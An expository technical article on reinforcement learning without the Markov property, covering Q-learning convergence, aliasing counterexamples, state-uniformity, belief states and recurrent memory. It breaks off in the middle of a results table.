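# Reasoning systems that keep working when states and rewards are not Markovian

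## What the Markov property says, and how simple environments break it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most of the theory assumes that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state and reward. This is the Markov property, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It lets an agent that knows the state forget how it got there. Even environments as simple as a bat-and-ball video game break it, because what the agent sees leaves out information needed to predict what happens next.

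Researchers have responded in three ways. Some rebuild the description of the situation so that the Markov assumption holds again. Others keep the incomplete description and choose learning rules that depend less on the assumption. A third group works with the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), Pei Wang's design for reasoning with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS counts the evidence for and against simple rules about partial descriptions and does not require a complete state. Judging whether it escapes the Markov assumption requires a precise definition of that assumption.

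### States, actions, rewards and returns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets up the problem in discrete time steps. At step t the agent is in a state Sₜ, which describes its situation, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. One example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge if the battery is low. Each can earns a reward of 1, and if the robot runs out of charge and needs rescuing, the reward is −3.

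A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The agent looks for a policy that does well over the long run and not only on the next step. The usual measure of the long run is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step and as 0.729 if it arrives three steps after that. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) call such an agent "myopic".

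### Two conditions

The Markov property places one condition on the next state and another on the reward. The condition on the state is

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, earlier history) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

and the condition on the reward is

Pr(Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′, earlier history) = Pr(Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′)

Both equations must hold for every history that can occur. "Earlier history" means all the states, actions and rewards before step t. The left side of each equation is a prediction based on the present and the earlier history, and it must equal the right side, which is a prediction based on the present alone.

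Textbooks usually combine the two conditions into one. In slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado requires that the joint probability of the next reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states, actions or rewards. The two forms are equivalent because the joint probability p(s′, r | s, a) always equals p(s′ | s, a) times p(r | s, a, s′). Keeping the two conditions separate is useful here because an environment can satisfy the first and break the second.

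Both conditions allow the future to be uncertain. The can-collecting robot may start a search with a high charge and end it with a high or low charge, and the model is still Markovian as long as the odds don't depend on how the robot came to have a high charge at the start.

### Where Q-learning uses the property

A standard method for learning a policy under these conditions is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry for the pair it has just used:

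Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r and s′ are the reward and state that followed, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest table entry for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose that Q(s, a) is 0, the step brought no reward, and the highest entry for the next state, s′, is 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the update raises Q(s, a) to 0.09. The entry rises without a reward because Q-learning bootstraps, which means that it updates one estimate from another instead of waiting for the rewards themselves. Bootstrapping spreads value backwards through the table from a rewarded state to the states that lead to it, one step per visit. It also relies on the Markov property, because the table has only one set of entries for s′ and uses it for every route into s′. This is valid only if the future after s′ does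 not depend on the route the agent took.

Plain Q-learning corrects one entry at a time, and so a reward at the end of a long sequence of actions needs many repetitions to reach the start of it. Eligibility traces speed this up. A trace is a fading record of recent state-action pairs. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, uses a version of Q-learning with traces that works as follows:

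1. The agent adds 1 to the trace e(s, a) of the pair it has just used.
2. It computes the error δ, which is the quantity in square brackets above.
3. It changes every entry in the table by α · δ · e(s, a), so that pairs with a larger trace change more.
4. It multiplies every trace by γλ, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the record fades.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, each trace is multiplied by 0.72 at every step, so a pair used three steps ago still receives about 37 percent of the correction. With λ = 0, the method is plain Q-learning. Traces connect a reward with events several steps back, but the agent uses them only to update the table. It still chooses actions by looking up only the current state, so traces do not serve as memory when it acts.

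### A bat that keeps moving

Hammer's paper compares Q-learning with OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), an implementation of NARS, on several toy problems. One of them, a simplified game of Pong, is a clear case of a broken state condition. A ball bounces around the screen and the agent has to get a bat under it. The agent never sees coordinates. It observes only whether the ball is to the left of the bat, to the right of it, or aligned with it. (An observation is what the agent is shown, which may leave out part of the state.) It has four actions, "left", "right", "stop" and "nothing", and the reward is 1 when the ball hits the bat and 0 otherwise.

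The trouble is that "left" sets the bat in motion rather than shifting it by one notch. The bat keeps moving left through later steps in which the agent chooses "nothing", until another movement command arrives. At two different moments in such a game, the ball may be directly above the bat and falling straight down, with one step of travel enough to carry a moving bat clear of it.

| | First moment | Second moment |
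|---|---|---|
| Last movement command | stop | left |
| Observation now | ball aligned | ball aligned |
| Action now | nothing | nothing |
| What the bat does | stays under the ball | travels on to the left |
| Next observation | ball aligned | ball right |

The agent has the same observation and takes the same action in both cases, but the probability that the ball is still aligned one step later is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The difference comes entirely from a command the agent gave earlier, which the observation does not record. The state condition therefore fails if one treats the observation as the state, as a Q-learning program does. The reward condition can fail too. If the ball comes down to the height of the bat during that step, the agent earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

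Hammer also says that when a command starts a movement instead of performing a step of fixed size, the outcome depends on a state-action combination before the last one. He contrasts this with environments he regards as Markovian, such as his version of Space Invaders, where "left" moves the player's ship by 5 percent of the screen's width and has no further effect.

Space Invaders also violates the Markov property. The agent receives only three observations (enemy left, right or aligned), and "enemy left" covers an enemy one step away as well as an enemy ten steps away. An agent that was aligned a moment ago and has since moved one step to the right could predict that one step to the left will probably realign it, which it could not predict from "enemy left" alone. Earlier history also helps in the same way with the distance, height and direction of the ball in Pong. The moving bat is still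 the sharpest violation in these games, and the one that interferes with the use of a particular command.

The standard model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has an underlying state that satisfies the Markov property, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. In Pong, the underlying state would be the positions and velocities of the ball and bat. Aliasing occurs when two different underlying states produce the same observation, as in the two moments above.

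An agent can sometimes play well despite aliasing. A memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, can do quite well in this game by going left when the ball is left, going right when it is right, and stopping when it is aligned. Such a policy never chooses "nothing" when "nothing" is ambiguous. However, a learning method may not find this policy.

### Coffee that nobody ordered

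The reward condition can fail while the state condition holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. The robot's state records only whether someone is requesting coffee now and whether the robot is delivering it now.

Suppose a user asks a robot for coffee at 2:00 one afternoon, and the robot brings a cup at 2:10. On a second afternoon, the robot brings a cup at 2:10 although nobody asked for one. On a third, the user asks at 2:00, and the robot brings one cup at 2:05 and another at 2:10. The state and action are the same at all three 2:10 deliveries, but only the first of these earns a reward. No reward probability that depends only on the current state and action can be right for all three.

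By contrast, if requests arrive at the same rate whatever happened before, the current description predicts the next state as well as the entire record of the day would. Only the reward depends on earlier events that the current description does not record, and such a reward is called non-Markovian.

Other tasks have the same structure but require more steps. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to acquire a treasure map, hire a guide or buy equipment, fetch the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. Visiting the map, guide, treasure and jeweller in that order earns rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. An agent that goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure gets 10, 0 and 0. Visiting the jeweller therefore earns 180 or nothing depending on what the agent did earlier, even though its position on the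 grid is the same. Rens and colleagues suggest that tasks with such rewards may be more the norm than the exception, and they mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant and the filing of legal documents, both of which must follow a fixed order. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how common such tasks are. It is hard to see how one would count them, because whether a task is Markovian depends on how someone has chosen to describe it.

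### A property of descriptions

According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the Markov property is best viewed as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The common practice of calling environments Markovian or non-Markovian is therefore misleading. Lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College give the example of a helicopter. If the state includes the helicopter's position and its linear and angular velocity, that is enough to determine where it will be next. If the state includes only position, the helicopter still flies the same way, but the past becomes relevant because an earlier position is needed to work out which way it is heading.

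This is easy to overlook in the example of the can-collecting robot. In the textbook model, a search that starts with a high charge leaves the charge high with a fixed probability. A real battery at 95 percent is much less likely to drop to "low" during a search than one at 55 percent, and a robot that remembered how many searches it had made since its last recharge could tell the two apart. The model is Markovian because it assumes a fixed probability, but the same two labels would probably not be Markovian on an actual robot.

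Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, turns this into a formal definition. Let h be the complete history of observations, rewards and actions up to now, and let φ be a function that reduces each history to a state, s = φ(h). The reduced description is Markovian if, for every action a, next state s′ and reward r,

P(s′, r | h, a) = P(s′, r | h̃, a) whenever φ(h) = φ(h̃)

If the function gives two histories the same label, they must also have the same prospects. In Pong, the function keeps only the latest observation, so it labels a history "ball aligned" whether the bat ends at rest or moving, even though the prospects differ. In the coffee example, it gives the same label to an afternoon with an open order and one without.

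Adding the missing information to the state can restore the Markov property without changing the environment. In Pong, the observation can include whether the bat is moving left, moving right or standing still. This increases the number of possible descriptions from three to nine and removes the ambiguity of "nothing". For the coffee robot, Gaon and Brafman propose adding a variable to the state for whether an order is open, so that the reward depends only on the present.

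Some teachers define "state" so that the Markov property can never fail. A course at McGill University (2026) teaches that only the current observation matters, and that anything the agent should have remembered counts as part of it. Under this definition, any description that violates the property was not a proper state. The definition is consistent and mathematically useful, but whoever writes the description has to work out what it must include.

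### Why the agent cannot simply remember everything

The complete history is a description that satisfies both conditions in every environment. If φ leaves each history unchanged, two histories with the same label are the same history, so they have the same prospects. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) calls this choice always sufficient "but not very useful".

An agent needs states to repeat because it learns probabilities by counting: it meets the same state many times, takes the same action, and notes how often each outcome follows. A complete history grows by one action, one observation and one reward at each step, so it never repeats within a single unbroken run. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent using the full history as its state would never encounter a state again and could get no benefit from a table. It would correct each entry once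 and never look it up afterwards. Hutter draws the same conclusion about estimating frequencies, since each history occurs only once and leaves nothing to average over.

Restarting Pong every round helps only at the beginning, where the first few steps recur from round to round. But three observations and four actions allow up to 12 continuations per step, so there can be up to 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, histories after ten steps, compared with 12 entries in the table that uses only the current observation.

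Sutton and Barto therefore ask for a state that is compact as well as Markovian. An agent with such a state can forget everything else without loss, because some policy that depends only on that state is optimal. Finding one is harder than the coffee example suggests, because whether a detail matters depends on the task. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with images. An agent that drives a car can usually ignore fine differences in an image, but an agent that buys paintings may need them to tell an original from a copy, which determines most of the price.

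## How Q-learning goes wrong without the Markov property

An agent without a compact Markov state can still run Q-learning. The update rule needs a label for the current situation, an action, a reward and the next label, and the arithmetic is the same whether the labels are states or partial observations. But the agent loses the guarantee that its table of Q-values will end up correct.

### The step of the proof that needs the property

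In a finite Markov decision process, the entries of the Q-learning table converge with probability 1 to the optimal values Q\*(s, a), the returns they are meant to estimate.

The theorem has other conditions besides the Markov property. The number of states must be finite, and *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) shows that Q-learning can fail with infinitely many. Rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do if the rate is 1/n at the nth visit. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) proves by an example that this last condition is necessary. In the example, every state gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0, so the correct value is 1 everywhere. If the agent leaves some state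 for good, a wrong starting entry for that state stays wrong.

The proof works with an operator H, which turns one table into another:

(HQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | s, a ]

Here E is the expected value. Q\* is the only table that H leaves unchanged, and H is a contraction: it shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications of H remove about 90 percent of the largest error in a table. But applying H requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) presents Q-learning as a data-driven version of the same iteration, in which the agent replaces the expectation with the one reward and next state it has just observed. The proof treats this sampled target as (HQ)(s, a) plus a random error with mean zero. The shrinking learning rates average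 out the errors, and the contraction moves the table towards Q\*.

The standard proof uses the Markov property to show that the error has mean zero. This requires the expected target, given the history so far, to equal (HQ)(s, a), which depends only on s and a. Without the property, the expected target also depends on the history. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, make this explicit by writing a separate operator F_h for each history h. Two visits to the same entry may then move it towards different values, and the standard proof does not determine where it ends up.

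### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example of the problems that can arise without the Markov property. The environment has two states, and the agent receives the same observation in both.

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | earns +1, leads to state 2 | earns −1, changes nothing |
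| Action B | earns −1, changes nothing | earns +1, leads to state 1 |

An agent that could see the state would earn +1 at every step, and with γ = 0.9 its return would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A deterministic memoryless policy can only choose A every time or B every time. If the agent starts in state 1 and always chooses A, it earns +1 once and −1 at every later step, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in state 2, its return is −10. Choosing between A and B with a coin toss at each step does better, with an expected return of 0.

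The gap between 10 and −8 grows in proportion to the rewards, so confusing just two states can reduce performance by an arbitrarily large amount. Singh and colleagues use this to reject the hope that performance declines gradually as an environment becomes less Markovian.

An agent that alternates between A and B gets a return of 10 if its first action is right. If its first action is wrong, it loses 1, stays in the same state and chooses the right action from then on, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The agent only has to remember its last action to alternate, and that action identifies the current state. The environment is always in state 2 after A, whether A moved it there or left it there, and always in state 1 after B.

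Q-learning without this memory has one observation and two entries, Q(A) and Q(B). Suppose both start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent always takes the action with the higher entry, choosing A if the entries are equal.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Q(A) afterwards | Q(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | +1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | A | −1 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | B | +1 | −0.001 | 0.100 |
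| 4 | 1 | B | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

After four steps the entries are equal again and the environment is back in state 1, so the cycle starts over. Each entry rises when its action succeeds and falls when the agent repeats the action, which lets the other entry overtake it. With a constant learning rate, the cycle never ends, and the agent earns 0 on average while it keeps learning. If learning stopped, the agent would repeat the action with the higher entry and earn −1 on every step after the first.

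One might blame the oscillation on the agent's changing behaviour. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning does converge in such problems if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but the limit depends on that policy. Suppose the agent chooses A 60 percent of the time throughout. A leads to state 2, so the environment spends 60 percent of its time there, where A is the wrong action. The average reward is then −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, and the entries converge to

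Q(B) = 0.2 + 0.9 × Q(B) = 2

Q(A) = −0.2 + 0.9 × Q(B) = 1.6

The table ranks B first, with an estimated return of 2, but an agent that always chooses B gets −8 at best. If the agent explores with A 40 percent of the time, the ranking reverses. In a Markov decision process, the exploration policy does not affect the values Q-learning converges to, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

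### What the coffee robot loses

The damage is milder for the coffee robot from the previous section. Suppose someone asks for coffee in half of all rounds, but the robot can no longer see the request when it decides whether to deliver. An unanswered request lapses at the end of the round. Each delivery subtracts 0.3 from the robot's reward and adds 1 if someone asked.

The robot earns nothing if it never delivers. If it always delivers, it earns 0.7 in half the rounds and −0.3 in the other half, an average of 0.2 per round. If it remembers the request and delivers only when there was one, it averages 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

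Q-learning converges here because one round has no effect on the next. With γ = 0.9 and one decision per round, the entry for delivering approaches 2 and the entry for waiting approaches 1.8. The robot learns to deliver every time, which is the best memoryless policy. It still loses 0.15 per round, or 43 percent of what it could earn. Another learning rule would not recover this loss, because the robot lacks the information it needs when it chooses.

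### The offset term

Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, isolate the part of each Q-learning update that comes from the failure of the Markov property. Their agent keeps an internal label, called the agent state, which it computes from the previous label, its last action and the new observation. The current observation alone is a special case. They call the extra part of the update the offset ζ. When the agent takes action a under label s, it is

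ζ = ( E[r | history] − E[r | s, a] ) + γ ( E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | history] − E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | s, a] )

The first bracket is the difference between the expected reward given the whole history and the average reward for this label and action. The second is the same difference for the value of the next label. The brackets correspond to the reward condition and the state condition of the Markov property, and both are zero when the property holds.

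For the coffee robot, the average reward for delivering is 0.2. The offset is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 when someone has asked and −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 when nobody has. The two cases are equally common, so the offsets cancel. They also cancel in the two-state example when the agent chooses A 60 percent of the time, because the offset for A is +1.2 on 40 percent of its uses and −0.8 on the other 60 percent.

This cancellation is the basis of their convergence theorem. If the agent explores with a fixed random policy, the process is statistically stable over time, and every combination of label and action keeps recurring, then the offset averages to zero whatever the table contains. The table converges to the unique solution of

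Q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ q(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r̄(s, a) is the average reward and q(s′ | s, a) the average probability of the next label, both taken over all the histories that share the label s. Q-learning thus finds the correct solution to an averaged problem, which may differ a great deal from the one the agent faces. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, write that without Markovian transitions and rewards "expectations have no stable solution". This is too strong, since under these conditions a stable solution exists. It just need not be a good one.

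Chandak and colleagues also bound the error in the learned values. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that predicting the next observation from the label and action instead of the complete history never changes the probability of any event by more than ε. Then the learned values differ from the best values achievable with the complete history by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 100ε and values lie between 0 and 10. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 1, and an ε of 0.1 or more makes the bound useless, because no error can exceed 10.

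The offset can also cause errors long before it averages out. Suppose coffee requests come in streaks of 20 rounds, and a robot with γ = 0 and a constant learning rate of 0.1 starts from the correct average of 0.2. After 20 rounds with requests, its entry for delivering has risen to about 0.64. Eleven rounds into the next streak without requests, the entry is below zero, and a robot that follows its table stops delivering, even though delivering every time still has a positive average reward. Chandak and colleagues include a term for this kind of error in their finite-time analysis, and note that a good bound on it seems unlikely without further assumptions about how quickly the influence of the past fades.

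Their experiments are only suggestive. They hid the velocities in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They also added a random walk in which each move depends on the sum of all past positions. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, seemed to learn nothing significant from the raw observations, but a version with a learned summary of the history solved the tasks. The published curves come from a single run of each.

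### Recent convergence results

Other researchers have proved convergence under broader conditions. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* gives a general theorem that requires the process to be ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run averages don't depend on where it started. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends the analysis to Q-learning with linear function approximation, where a weighted sum of features replaces the table. When this method converges, it reaches the same limit as it would on an artificial Markov process built from the real one's long-run behaviour, much like the averaged problem above.

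The most recent of these results, in *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026), concerns soft Q-learning, which replaces the hard maximum in the update with a smoothed one. The proof again relies on the non-Markovian error averaging to zero under a fixed exploration policy. It does not bound the gap between the learned policy and a good one, which requires structure "that a general non-Markovian environment does not provide".

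These theorems do little to help the two-state agent, because it already has a limit under a fixed exploration policy, and that limit is bad. In practice, agents also tend to shift towards the actions the table currently ranks highest. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Perkins and Pendrith: stable solutions exist if the agent's exploration changes smoothly with its estimates, but there is a counterexample for the common ε-greedy rule, which takes the top-ranked action except for a small share of random choices. In the two-state problem, the smooth solution is the coin flip, with both entries at 0. The ε-greedy rule cannot stay there, because the slightest difference between the entries makes it heavily favour one action.

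### Correct values without the Markov property

There are also non-Markovian processes on which Q-learning finds the optimal values. Majeed and Hutter identify the condition that makes this possible. Let Q\*(h, a) be the best expected return after history h and action a, and let φ reduce each history to a label, as before. The condition, which they call state-uniformity, is

Q\*(h, a) = Q\*(h̃, a) for every action a, whenever φ(h) = φ(h̃)

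State-uniformity is a weaker condition than the Markov property, which requires histories with the same label to have the same odds for the next label and reward. State-uniformity requires only that they have the same optimal values, so the odds can differ, and even change over time, as long as the differences cancel out in the expected return.

The proof repairs the step that failed earlier. Each history still has its own operator F_h, but under state-uniformity all these operators leave Q\* unchanged, and each multiplies the table's distance from Q\* by at most γ. Successive updates therefore pull the table towards Q\* even when they apply different operators. For the same reason, the exploration policy doesn't affect the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action under every label. The two-state example violates state-uniformity because A is worth 10 in state 1 and 8 in state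 2.

In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) works through two processes that satisfy it. The first has one action and four underlying states, which the agent sees as two labels. The numbers below use γ = 0.9.

| Underlying state | Label | Reward | Next label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | always 1 | 4.74 |
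| 01 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5.26 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | always 0 | 5.26 |

The chance of moving from label 0 to the more valuable label 1 depends on the underlying state. The process always makes this move from state 10, but only half the time from state 00. State 00 gives an extra reward of 0.24, which exactly makes up for the lower chance. Majeed started Q-learning from wrong values of 8 and 3, and the average over 40 runs converged to the correct ones.

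That process involves no decisions, so Majeed's second example adds a choice between two keys. The environment accepts the right key with a probability equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, with a minimum of 1 percent. This probability depends on the entire history and need not converge. The reward also depends on the history. For the right key under the first label, it is 3 − γ − 2γp, where p is the current probability of acceptance. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the agent is more likely to reach a good label next, but its immediate reward drops from 2.08 to 1.2. These effects cancel, so the value of the right key stays at 3. Q-learning again found the optimal values, this time over 50 runs.

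Both examples show that Q-learning can succeed without the Markov property. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, because Majeed chose the rewards to offset the changing odds exactly, and few natural environments would do that by chance. The condition is more likely to hold when a description merges situations that are equally good. The theorem also requires the values to be exactly equal. Majeed leaves open whether it extends to approximately equal values, and points out that this would be a special case of Q-learning with function approximation, which sometimes diverges.

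Majeed and Hutter call state-uniformity necessary and sufficient for convergence, while Chandak and colleagues prove convergence without assuming it. The two results are compatible because they concern different limits. State-uniformity is necessary for convergence to the optimal values, because a table with one entry per label cannot hold two different values for the same label. Without it, the table can still converge to the solution of the averaged problem.

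### Which violations do harm

A violation of the Markov property is harmful if it makes the agent earn less than it could. Wrong values alone do not make it harmful. Suppose the robot incurs no penalty for delivering coffee. The reward still depends on a request the robot has forgotten. With γ = 0.9, the true value of delivering is 5.5 after a request and 4.5 otherwise, but Q-learning settles on 5 for both. The robot still earns the maximum of 0.5 per round, because always delivering is as good as delivering only on request. With a penalty of 0.3 per delivery, the same violation reduces its earnings by 0.15 per round.

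In the costly coffee task and the two-state problem, no memoryless policy does as well as one with memory. Q-learning can also miss an optimal policy that is memoryless. Singh and colleagues describe a process in which two routes pass through the same ambiguous observation, and only one leads to a reward of 2. One can turn this into a choice between two doors. The left door gives no reward and leads to a corridor with a reward of 2 at the end. The right door gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to an identical-looking corridor with no reward at the end. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1.8 and going right is worth 0.1, so "always left" is the best policy of any kind and requires no memory.

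Q-learning uses a single value V for both corridors. Its entries converge to 0.9V for the left door and 0.1 + 0.9V for the right, so the right door's entry is higher by 0.1 whatever V is. More exploration doesn't help because it only changes V. Bootstrapping causes the error by replacing what happened in the corridor with an average over both corridors. An agent that credited each door with the rewards that actually followed would choose correctly.

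The same thing could happen in Pong, where a good memoryless policy exists but an ambiguous observation lies on many routes to the reward. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, but Q-learning often does poorly in them. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general.

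## The first view: rebuild a Markov state

Q-learning goes wrong in these examples because its table has one entry for situations with different prospects. The most direct remedy is to keep the learning rule and give it a better description of the state. In the two-state problem, for instance, the agent can use its last action as the state. The Markov property then holds, and Q-learning converges to the correct values.

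Some tasks, such as the two-state problem and the costly coffee task, require memory, and a better learning rule cannot replace it. Rebuilding a Markov state provides that memory and lets the agent use the existing results and methods that assume the Markov property, including convergence proofs and efficient ways to explore. It is difficult to find a summary of the past that is complete enough to be Markovian but small enough to learn from.

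### Adding the missing variable

The simplest summary is a variable that records exactly what the observation omits, such as the motion of the bat in Pong. Gaon and Brafman write that adding such a variable can make rewards Markovian in all but pathological cases, but they note that earlier methods for doing so worked offline, with complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. A designer with that knowledge can write the variable down, but an agent that has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward cannot.

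### Windows of recent observations

An agent can instead treat a window of its last few observations and actions as the state. A single frame of an Atari video game does not show which way things are moving, but researchers usually assume that four consecutive frames fully describe the game's state (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*). A few past steps also suffice in many robot-control tasks that hide the robot's velocity, because the agent can work out velocity from successive positions.

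The objection to windows is that the table grows exponentially with their length. With three observations and four actions, as in Pong, each added step multiplies the table's size by 12.

| Observations in the window | Actions between them | Possible windows | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 144 |
| 3 | 2 | 432 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 3 | 5,184 | 20,736 |
| 5 | 4 | 62,208 | 248,832 |

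A computer can easily store 1,728 numbers, but the agent needs a lot of experience to learn them. If each entry needs 40 visits and the agent spreads its visits evenly, 12 entries take 480 steps and 1,728 entries take 69,120. Some windows never occur, so the agent has fewer entries to fill than these figures assume, but its visits are never spread evenly, which increases the number of steps. A table also shares nothing between entries, so what the agent learns after "left, left, aligned" does not help it after "right, left, aligned", even if the best action is the same.

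A window can also be too short. If the agent in Pong chooses "left" and then "nothing" three times, a window with two actions contains only "nothing". Unless the observations reveal the motion, the agent again cannot tell a moving bat from a resting one. The coffee robot has the same problem when a request is older than its window. A longer window still leaves out older events, and if the window is the complete history, no state ever repeats.

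### Belief states

A belief state replaces the list of past observations with a probability for each hidden state. Its size depends on the number of hidden states and not on the length of the history. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts which state the environment has moved to. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

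For example, a coffee robot might have a microphone but no way to see requests. A waiting user tends to ask again, so the microphone picks up speech in 80 percent of steps with an open order and in 10 percent of steps without one. New orders arrive with probability 0.2 when none is open, and an open order stays open until the robot delivers. The robot assigns probability 0.3 to an order being open, then waits for one step and hears speech.

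| | Order open | No open order |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Prediction for the next step | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Probability of hearing speech | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Prediction × probability | 0.352 | 0.056 |
| New belief (divided by 0.408) | 0.86 | 0.14 |

If the robot had heard nothing, its belief in an open order would have dropped to 0.15. If each delivery has a reward of −0.3, plus 1 when an order is open, delivering now has an expected reward of 0.56 after speech and −0.15 after silence.

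The belief satisfies the Markov property for both transitions and rewards. The current belief and the action determine the probability of each next observation and, together with that observation, the next belief. The expected reward also depends only on the belief and the action. Earlier observations add nothing, because the belief already contains everything they reveal about the hidden state. A POMDP with a known model therefore becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs.

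Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, call this reduction conceptually powerful but say it needs a known or accurately estimated model and can require a lot of computation. A robot without a model would not know the three probabilities used in the example. If the microphone actually picks up speech in 40 percent of steps without an order, the belief after hearing speech should be 0.61, not 0.86. Beliefs also vary continuously, so the agent cannot list them in a table. The number of hidden states can also be large, since an environment with ten hidden yes-or-no facts has 1,024 of them to track. Belief states are therefore most useful where the rules are known. For the game Battleship, Tao and colleagues use the average score of an optimal belief-based player as the ceiling for learning agents.

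### Recurrent and transformer memory

Neural networks can learn a summary without a model of the environment. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, hₜ, and recomputes it at each step from the previous list and the new observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent chooses its action from hₜ, a list whose length stays the same however many steps have passed. A transformer instead rereads a fixed window of recent inputs at each step, but it applies the same weights to every window, so it needs no separate entry for each. Similar histories tend to produce similar outputs, and experience with one carries over to the others. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such memory models can in principle resolve every form of partial observability, because they can compress the past into an approximation of the underlying Markov state.

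The first reply to the objection about storing histories is that the agent can compress them instead. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) provide evidence that this compression can be easy. They gave the recurrent part of the network random weights and never changed them. Only the layers that process its output, and an image encoder where the task needed one, learned from experience. One of their networks, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), multiplies each number in the list by a constant of magnitude below 1 and then adds the new input, so old inputs gradually fade. With a constant of 0.99, about 8 percent of an input remains after 256 steps. The other, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), has gates that control how much of the old list it replaces.

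In the first test in the table below, the agent sees a single bit, followed by a long run of zeros, and must then report the bit. The other rows give average scores on games and control tasks with missing information.

| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
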